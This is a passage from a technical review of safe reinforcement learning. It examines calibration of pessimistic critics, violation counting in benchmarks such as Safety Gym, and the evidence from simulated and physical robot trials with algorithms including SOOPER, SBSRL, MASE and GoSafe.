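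As with Ma and colleagues' certificates, the guarantee stops holding when the policy changes, because new runs are no longer like the old ones. The change is usually harmful because training favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose a critic underestimates the cost by at most 4 on flat ground but by 10 on a sandy slope. The old policy stays on flat ground, so the calibration runs give a margin of 4. Training then changes the policy to cross the slope, because the critic's cost estimate there is low. The margin of 4 was correct for the old policy but now fails in nearly every run.

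Updates must be very small to limit the damage. If an update changes the probability of any set of actions in a state by at most v, the 90% guarantee can fall by up to v for each step of a run. To lose no more than 5 percentage points over 100 steps, v must be at most 0.0005. Bharadhwaj and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used an update limit of 0.01, which allows an average v of up to about 0.07 and leaves no guarantee after 100 steps.

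The designer could recalibrate after every update, but 500 updates with 99 runs each would take 49,500 runs, all with policies not yet certified. The designer could also reuse old runs, giving more weight to those that the new policy would be more likely to produce. A run's weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each of 100 actions, the weight is about 13,800, so a few runs can dominate the result.

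Shielding creates the same problem even after the networks stop changing. Adding a margin of 4 to the critic changes which actions the shield allows, so the learner no longer follows the policy that produced the calibration data. The designer has to fix the margin first and then test the shielded policy on new runs.

Zhang and colleagues' bandit method does not need future data to resemble past data, but it relies on quick feedback and on being able to return to the safe seed.

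### The case for uncalibrated pessimism

A critic can reduce harm without being calibrated, because the learner often only needs a correct ranking of the actions by danger. Suppose two actions have true costs of 10 and 20, and the critic predicts 3 and 6. Both predictions are far too low, but a learner that picks the action with the lower prediction still chooses the safer one. However, a certificate based on the critic that this action's cost is below 5 would be false, since its true cost is 10.

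The experiments support this more modest use. In five simulated robot tasks, Conservative Safety Critics had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods and earned similar or higher rewards. One of those earlier methods, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues adapted for the comparison, used an ensemble of 20 critics instead of deliberate overestimation. It also reached a near-zero failure rate, but much later. After the first few episodes, Kwon and colleagues' shield matched or lowered the average cost in all five of their tasks.

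Such methods also work on problems the proofs don't yet cover, since they need no norm bound, known dynamics or exact distances between states. Fiedler and colleagues found that implementations of SafeOpt usually set the width of their confidence intervals by a rule of thumb too, so the contrast with bandits is smaller in practice than in theory.

But a critic that starts with no safety data has to learn from failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues state that a learner with only a failure signal must fail a few times if all its data come from its own exploration. A few failures may be acceptable for a simulated robot that falls over, but not for a car in traffic. For driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory of unsafe states from existing data instead.

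An overly pessimistic critic can overestimate every action's risk so much that none passes the test. Without the fallback, Bharadhwaj and colleagues' learner would then stop acting.

A lower failure rate during training does not bound how often the next policy will fail. To get a bound, a designer has to stop training and test the final policy. The designer needs 299 independent runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that this policy fails in less than 1% of runs.

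## Violations counted in deep reinforcement learning benchmarks

In a simulator, 299 test runs take only computing time, so researchers can count violations directly. They usually do this on a few benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks for comparing methods under the same conditions.

### What the benchmarks measure

One common benchmark is OpenAI's Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazard zones and movable vases. Each step the robot spends inside a hazard zone adds 1 to its violation total, and hitting a vase or knocking it away too fast adds more. An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps and has a violation limit of 25, so a robot that spends 2.5% of its time in hazard zones still counts as safe. Safety-Gymnasium is a successor to Safety Gym. A third benchmark, RWRL (for "real-world reinforcement learning"), adds limits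 to standard control tasks. For example, a cart that swings a pole upright has to stay near the middle of its track.

The meaning of "zero violations" therefore depends on the study. Oh and colleagues count any entry into a failure state as a violation, while Bharadhwaj and colleagues count each episode that ends in failure. Most other studies allow some unsafe steps and count a violation only when the average cost exceeds the budget.

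Average cost can hide high-cost episodes, and cost at the end of training can hide earlier violations. If the budget is 25 per episode, a learner that incurs a cost of 60 per episode for 1,000 episodes and 25 for the next 4,000 ends training within budget, but its early episodes exceed the budget by a total of 35,000.

Wendl and colleagues report the largest average cost at any point in training, averaging over 128 episodes each time. This is a strict test of average cost, because chance alone will push some of the many averages up, but it does not measure the cost of the worst episode. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* reports both the average and the maximum.

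Reward matters too, because a robot that never moves can easily avoid hazards.

### Results of the neural versions

Four of the algorithms with proofs for continuous systems also have versions for deep reinforcement learning. The table summarises their main simulated tests.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Runs per task | Supplied beforehand | Safety during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | Three Safety Gym tasks, seen through camera images | 10 | 200,000 steps without a safety penalty | Far fewer violations than the three baselines | Slightly below the best baseline |
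| SOOPER | Point robot, cart and pole, walker, humanoid, race car | 5 | A cautious policy from altered simulators | Largest average cost within budget in all five | At least equal to every baseline that stayed safe |
| SBSRL | Point robot, race car, humanoid, cart and pole, four-legged robot | 25 | A fixed set of earlier data | Within budget in all five | Above the safe baselines |
| MASE | Two Safety Gym tasks with obstacles in fixed places | 5 | An emergency stop | No episode over budget | Below most baselines after training |

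As and colleagues compared ActSafe with CPO and two methods that, like ActSafe, learn a model of the environment. One of these, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward than ActSafe but had a much higher safety cost. The other, BSRP-Lag, generally did worse than ActSafe on both measures. All the methods had the same 200,000 warm-up steps (200 episodes, or 4% of training). As and colleagues explain that a network with random initial weights cannot keep a learner safe until it has some data. The warm-up stands for a period of supervised practice, and the safety claim applies only afterward.

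Safety limits also helped ActSafe explore. In a version of the cart task that gives reward only near the goal, ActSafe learned enough from a million steps of exploration. An explorer with no safety limit needed 1.25 million because it also spent time in unsafe states irrelevant to the task. In the Mars simulations, a safety constraint helped by keeping the rover from getting stuck.

SOOPER's baselines were two standard CMDP solvers, CRPO and a primal-dual method, and SAILR, which, like SOOPER, switches to a backup policy. All of them started from the same cautious policy, which Wendl and colleagues trained in simulators with different physical properties, such as a longer pole or weaker motors. In another test, they trained the starting policy on 2 million recorded steps, the equivalent of 2,000 Safety Gym episodes. SOOPER again stayed within budget and earned more reward than the baselines.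 This starting policy took a large amount of data to produce, whereas a bandit learner's safe seed can be a single heater setting.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares SBSRL with SOOPER and with MBPO, a learner that makes no pessimistic allowance for model errors. MBPO exceeded the budget in some tasks. The 25 runs per task come from five initial models, each trained on the same data and then used for five further learning runs. If all 25 runs were independent, zero violations would rule out violation rates above about 11% of runs with 95% confidence. But runs that share an initial model may succeed or fail together. If only the five models count as independent, the data rule out only rates above 45%. The same limit applies to SOOPER's five runs per task.

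### How MASE avoids violations

MASE never exceeded the safety budget in two Safety Gym tasks, while TRPO (which ignores safety), CPO and a Lagrangian version of TRPO exceeded it repeatedly. Sauté RL, a newer method designed to keep every episode within budget, exceeded it in some episodes. MASE found better policies than Sauté RL with less data, but after training it got less reward than the other baselines.

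These tests provide little evidence about MASE's confidence intervals. Each episode had a budget of 20, each step had a cost of 0 or 1, and the learner could see its total cost so far. With at least 1 unit of budget left, no single action could exceed the limit, so MASE allowed every action. Its Gaussian process mattered only when less than 1 unit was left. A learner that counted its costs and stopped at that point would also have had no violations.

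MASE therefore avoided violations mostly by using its emergency stop. In 500 episodes, it used the stop 154 times with the point robot and 397 times with the car. In the last 100 episodes, it still used the stop 24 and 46 times, respectively.

Comparing MASE with a method that stops immediately *after* exceeding the budget shows how much the violation count depends on the definition of a violation. The two methods had similar average rewards and costs, but the other method exceeded the budget in most episodes and MASE never did. This difference hardly matters if the budget represents tyre wear, but it matters a great deal if the next unit of cost is a fatal collision.

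### Methods without a comparable proof

CPO and Lagrangian methods are the usual baselines, and they generally have more violations during training. This is partly by design, because a Lagrangian method raises its penalty after the cost exceeds the limit and so often learns where the limit is by crossing it. Comparisons of training violations therefore evaluate such methods on a property they are not designed to guarantee.

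Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, Conservative Safety Critics, aims to reduce failures during training and cuts them by up to half without needing a safe policy, earlier data or an emergency stop. None of the studies of ActSafe, SOOPER, SBSRL or MASE includes it as a baseline, so readers cannot tell from the published counts which method is safer. A fair comparison would also have to give each method the same prior knowledge.

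Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium, and their learners' final rewards matched or exceeded those of learners without a safety filter. The result shows that an ordinary learner can do well with a good ready-made filter, but not that a learner can safely discover which actions are dangerous. The theorem also requires a perfect filter, which a finite number of safe runs cannot establish.

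### Pessimism, backup policies and solvers

Experiments that remove one part at a time give better evidence about why these learners stay safe.

Removing pessimism usually made the algorithms less safe. As and colleagues first tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole. The full method incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that used the average model did. The full method also ended with lower reward because it was more cautious. In SBSRL's tests with neural networks, a version that used the average prediction of its five cost critics earned about as much reward as the full method but stayed within budget less reliably.

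ActSafe's usual solver uses a logarithmic penalty to keep the policy away from the cost limit. When As and colleagues replaced it with a Lagrangian solver but kept the pessimistic costs, the learner no longer stayed within the limit throughout training. Part of ActSafe's advantage over the baselines therefore comes from its solver rather than its treatment of uncertainty.

SOOPER relies mainly on switching to its backup policy. When Wendl and colleagues gave CRPO the same switching rule, it also learned safely, but more slowly and with less reward than SOOPER. The backup policy can be very simple. In a test with a smaller goal, SAILR also kept the cost within budget using a hand-written rule that just braked the robot.

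The cautious policy mattered more for reward. When the learner used this policy only as a backup and trained its own from scratch, the learner failed to learn the task in 200 episodes. It succeeded when it also started training from the cautious policy.

SOOPER ends a simulated episode when it switches to the backup policy. When this termination was removed, the learner got no signal that it was relying on the backup policy, and costs stayed high on the cart and the race car.

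### The gap between the theorem and the network

The neural versions of ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL all measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, which may not be calibrated. Wendl and colleagues say their ensemble gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. In additional experiments they vary the size of the uncertainty penalty, but this does not measure how often the intervals contain the true next state.

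SOOPER's theorem gives a formula for the penalty's weight, but in the experiments the weight is a setting to tune. On the cart task, a larger weight kept the cost within budget more consistently but gave less reward. As and colleagues also tune ActSafe's weight. Such tuning is safe only where violations do no real harm, as in the terrain simulations.

The theorems and the experiments also differ in less obvious ways. SOOPER's theorem limits the discounted cost, in which later steps count less, while its experiments measure the undiscounted cost. The theorem also assumes that the learner finds the best policy for its current model, but the neural version makes a fixed number of training updates. ActSafe's solver can keep every update within the limit only if its estimates are unbiased, a condition that As and colleagues acknowledge they cannot formally meet.

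The SBSRL paper states that its theorems do not apply to the neural version, which uses five networks with no guarantee that any of them is close to the true dynamics. Even the tests with Gaussian processes depart from the theory, because they use only 30 sampled models, far fewer than the theorem requires, and penalise violations instead of forbidding them.

The main tests with Gaussian processes also draw a new random prediction at every step instead of following one sampled model throughout, and the theorem does not cover this. Neither this version nor the one that follows the theorem's sampling method had any violations on the pendulum or the cart. A third version, which draws new models after each update, slightly exceeded the cart's budget of 1.5. Its reported mean and standard deviation match a single overrun of about 0.13 in one of the five runs.

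The theorem guarantees that the learner will be safe only if certain assumptions hold. If nobody has checked them, a safe run is consistent with the theorem but does not test it, because the safety may be due to the theorem's mechanism, an easy task or a very cautious backup policy. An unsafe run would not refute the theorem either, since the ensemble might have been badly calibrated.

SOOPER stayed safe in all its simulations despite the gap in its safety theorem, so such tests reveal little about whether a proof is sound. The tasks may not have contained a series of gambles like the sandy slopes, or the backup policy may have been cautious enough to keep the agent safe anyway.

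The simulations provide useful evidence about robustness. Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1. These errors do not fit the theorem's assumption of additive Gaussian noise, and the cautious policy had been trained without them, but SOOPER still stayed within budget in all five tasks. SOOPER was also safe with each of three backup policies that differed in how cautious they were.

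However, the researchers had created both the training simulator and the test simulator, so they knew how much the two differed and made each policy cautious enough for that difference. With a real robot, the designer does not know how much the robot differs from the simulator.

### What resets hide

In Safety Gym, a robot that enters a hazard zone incurs a cost and can drive out again. At the start of the next episode, the simulator puts the robot, the goal and the vases in new places. In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' tests, the learner gets an undamaged robot after every failure. A learner can therefore improve by using data from a mistake that would destroy a real machine.

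Resets also keep such tests from showing whether a learner can recover from a bad state on its own. In an episodic benchmark, the Mars rover without a return test would have been stuck for at most the rest of the episode. The SBSRL paper acknowledges that its method in effect needs manual resets, which are difficult to provide in practice.

The failure rate per episode is a poor measure of safety when the learner cannot recover from its first failure. Suppose a learner destroys its robot in 1% of episodes. Over 5,000 episodes, a benchmark would record about 50 failures and might show steady improvement. With only one robot, the learner would have a 50% chance of losing it within 69 episodes. Halving the failure rate, the largest reduction that Bharadhwaj and colleagues report, would raise that number to about 139 episodes.

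## Trials on physical robots

A physical robot has delays, motors and sensors that nobody has modelled exactly, and a mistake can break the robot. In some trials, the learner tunes a few settings of an existing controller, and each run counts as one bandit round. In others, a neural network learns a complete driving policy.

### Thirty flights of a quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the controller of a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, whose position they tracked with overhead cameras. In the first task, the drone had five seconds to move one metre and settle. The learner adjusted two gains, which determine how strongly the controller reacts to errors in position and speed. The allowed range for each gain, −0.6 to 0.1, deliberately included positive values, which are certain to cause a crash. The safe seed was a pair of gains that flew the drone stably but poorly. A setting counted as unsafe if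 it performed much worse than this seed, so it could be unsafe without coming close to a crash. In 30 flights, the learner found a much faster and smoother response and never tried an unsafe setting.

Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the kernel's settings before the experiments, because refitting them to the new data might produce intervals that do not contain the true function. In this respect the trial was a better test than the terrain simulations, in which such settings were adjusted after the results were seen.

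Thirty flights without a violation are compatible with a violation rate as high as about 10%. If each flight has an independent probability p of a violation, the probability of no violations in n flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is roughly the 95% upper limit on the violation rate after n flights without a violation. With 60 such flights, the limit would be about 5%. For the drone, this limit is only a rough guide because the learner chose each setting using the results of earlier flights.

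SafeOpt's δ is also harder to test than a violation rate per flight, because it covers the whole tuning process. To show that it is below 5%, researchers would need about 60 tuning processes without a violation. At 30 flights each, that is 1,800 flights, or two and a half hours in the air counting only the five-second manoeuvres. That is feasible with a drone, but the published trial is far smaller.

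The trials ran continuously without human help, so the drone presumably flew back to its starting point after each flight. It did not have to arrive there exactly, because Berkenkamp and colleagues treated differences in starting position as part of the measurement noise.

### A crash caused by the wrong limit

In the second task, the drone made the same movement with a more sophisticated controller. The controller's two parameters set how quickly the drone corrects an error and how strongly it damps the resulting motion. Berkenkamp and colleagues first defined safety as a limit on the average distance from the target. The learner moved towards more aggressive settings, which follow the target closely but also amplify measurement noise. Eventually the drone had a serious crash, and the researchers stopped the experiment.

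The confidence intervals may have been correct throughout, because they covered the tracking error, while the crash depended on how violently the drone rotated. Berkenkamp and colleagues then limited the drone's angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, and the learner stopped expanding its certified set before violating either limit. The movement is difficult to perform below 0.4 radians per second, so most usable settings produced angular velocities within 0.1 radians per second of the new limit.

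The drone also learned to follow a circle with a radius of one metre, starting at 1 metre per second. Speed was a context in this task. The learner always flew at the highest speed for which it could already certify at least one setting from its data, and used the results to certify settings for higher speeds. The drone reached 1.8 metres per second while staying within the limits.

Researchers have used safe Bayesian optimization on larger machines too. In *Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Widmer, Kang and colleagues (2023) tuned the gains of a walking robot's controller, which relied on a simplified model of the robot's body. They report that the method safely improved several gaits in simulation and on the real robot. Wendl and colleagues also list Kirschner and colleagues' 2019 work on a particle accelerator as a real-world success of the method.

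### Changing controllers during a run

SafeOpt does not change its choice of settings during a run. If the drone takes off with a pair of gains and starts to wobble after one second, the learner still waits for the score. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021) point out in *GoSafe* that a robot's operator can watch the state during a run and intervene. Their algorithm uses this to reach safe settings that SafeOpt cannot.

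Suppose a controller for balancing a pole has settings from 0 to 10, of which 0 to 3 and 7 to 10 are safe. SafeOpt starts at 2 and never gets past 3. GoSafe can try setting 8 without having certified it if it has learned that another setting, such as 2, can recover the pole from any lean of up to 20°. It runs setting 8 and switches to setting 2 if the lean approaches 20°. If the run ends without a switch, setting 8 is safe, and SafeOpt's usual rule can expand the certified set from there.

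To know when a rescue will work, GoSafe certifies pairs that consist of a setting a and a starting state x. A new pair (a′, x′) joins the certified set if some certified pair (a, x) satisfies

l(a, x) − Lₐ · d(a, a′) − Lₓ · d(x, x′) ≥ 0,

where l is the pessimistic estimate of the smallest safety margin during the run. The formula omits a small allowance for rounding states to a grid. It is SafeOpt's rule with a second distance, which accounts for the change in starting state.

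Baumann and colleagues prove that every run of their algorithm, GoSafe, stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ, even when the learner tries uncertified settings. This holds because the learner only switches to certified pairs. GoSafe also finds the best setting overall, but only if the run with that setting stays among states from which a learned backup can recover. For example, if the best controller first swings the pole to 30° and no learned backup can recover from there, GoSafe will interrupt it every time.

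GoSafe improves on the bandit view by using the system's state, which causes most of the difficulties in MDPs. It can skip a range of unsafe controller settings because the learner can load any setting between runs. A Mars rover cannot skip unsafe terrain in the same way, since it has to drive over the ridge to reach the plateau.

### Tests on a pendulum and a robot arm

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pole attached to its end. The learner adjusted two controller gains. It made 20 runs with SafeOpt's rule and then 100 more to learn which starting states were recoverable. It then began trying gains that it had not certified as safe. It interrupted most of these runs, but eventually found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never dropped in several repetitions of the full procedure.

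A standard method that avoids likely violations but does not guarantee safety found a similarly good controller after only 28 and 18 runs in two repetitions, but the pole failed 10 times in the first and 7 times in the second. These failures show that the task was dangerous for a less cautious method, which makes GoSafe's lack of failures more informative. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the safety rule, since the other method also assumed a smoother function to explore faster. GoSafe used a constant interval width, so the trial did not test its joint guarantee.

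GoSafe has to start runs from states it selects to learn which states are recoverable. This requires more than resetting the robot to one fixed start, and the number of states on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) removes both problems by learning backups from runs the robot makes anyway. If a run with setting a was safe and passed through state x, then a is a valid backup for x, however the robot gets there next time. A five-second run with 50 measurements per second can therefore provide backups for up to 250 states.

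The learner has to switch to the backup early because the robot may move between measurements. If a pole can tilt at most 3° further between two measurements and the backup works up to 20°, the learner must switch by 17°. More frequent measurements would allow a later switch. In their pendulum trial, Baumann and colleagues measured the state only 50 times per second, whereas 1,000 is typical in robotics.

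Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a real seven-joint robot arm, a system too complex for GoSafe. The arm had to follow a path, and its safe settings formed separate regions. They report that GoSafeOpt found better controllers than SafeOpt.

These backups work for limits on each state, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle, but not for limits on total cost. Suppose the budget is 10 and an earlier run reached state x at a cost of 2, then added 7, for a total of 9. If a new setting reaches x at a cost of 6, switching to the old setting brings the total to 13. SOOPER avoids this problem by adding the cost so far to its prediction. The proofs for GoSafe and GoSafeOpt also assume that the same setting always produces the same motion from the same state. With random disturbances, one safe run from a state would not guarantee that the next is safe.

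### A race car that learns its own policy

SOOPER and SBSRL have both learned to drive a real remote-controlled race car. The car has to reach a goal behind a row of tyres without hitting them, and the controller issues 60 commands per second. Because of delays in the motors and cameras, the latest measurement is already out of date, so the network in the SBSRL trial received the last five sets of measurements and commands. Each set has seven numbers for the car's state and two for the command, for 45 inputs in all.

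| | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | Backup policy from a physics simulator | 25,000 recorded steps of real driving with a safe but weak policy |
| Learning trials | Five repetitions | Three repetitions of 75 episodes |
| Average cost during learning | Within budget throughout | Within budget throughout |
| Reward | About twice that of the starting policy | Higher than that of the starting policy |

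SOOPER's trial was a real test of its backup policy because the researchers did not choose how much the simulator differed from the car. Wendl and colleagues then repeated the trial with a backup policy trained on 25,000 steps of real driving (about ten minutes). The car again stayed within budget in five repetitions. The new policy was not a fully independent source of safety, because the policy from the simulator had driven the car while they collected the data.

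*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares SBSRL with a version that starts from the same data but uses only the ensemble's average cost prediction. That version had higher costs during learning, which suggests that pessimism also helps on a real car.

The reported costs are averages over the repetitions. With SBSRL's budget of 15, three episodes with costs of 5, 5 and 30 would meet the budget because their average is about 13. Three episodes also give only a very rough estimate of the expected cost.

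Even if all 225 SBSRL episodes had been within budget, the 3/n limit of 1.3% would be too optimistic, because the episodes are not independent. If only the repetitions count as independent, three clean ones cannot rule out that up to 63% of such learning processes would include a violation. (The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because 3/n is too rough for such a small n.)

The two papers also provide less varied evidence than trials on two separate robots would, because the SBSRL trial copied SOOPER's set-up. Both trials used neural networks that the papers' safety theorems do not cover.

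### Limits, obstacles and resets

People made many of the decisions that kept these robots safe. For the race car, cost represents the kinetic energy lost in a collision, so hitting a tyre at twice the speed quadruples the cost. The SBSRL budget deliberately allows light contact, which is reasonable for tyres but would not be for pedestrians. A car could therefore brush the tyres in every episode and still have a perfect safety record.

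The harm in all these trials was also immediate, unlike delayed hazards such as the rover's shaded valley. A drone crashes, a pole drops or a car hits a tyre within seconds of the action that caused it, and the learner can measure the result before its next run.

Resets matter as much as limits. In SBSRL's case, a person effectively has to put the car back at its start. Unlike a reset in a simulator, this restores the robot's position but leaves worn tyres, bent parts and a partly drained battery as they are. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest treating battery level as a context, like the outside temperature for a heater. But the learner affects the battery level, unlike the weather, because every flight drains the battery, so even the drone's 30 flights were not entirely separate bandit rounds.
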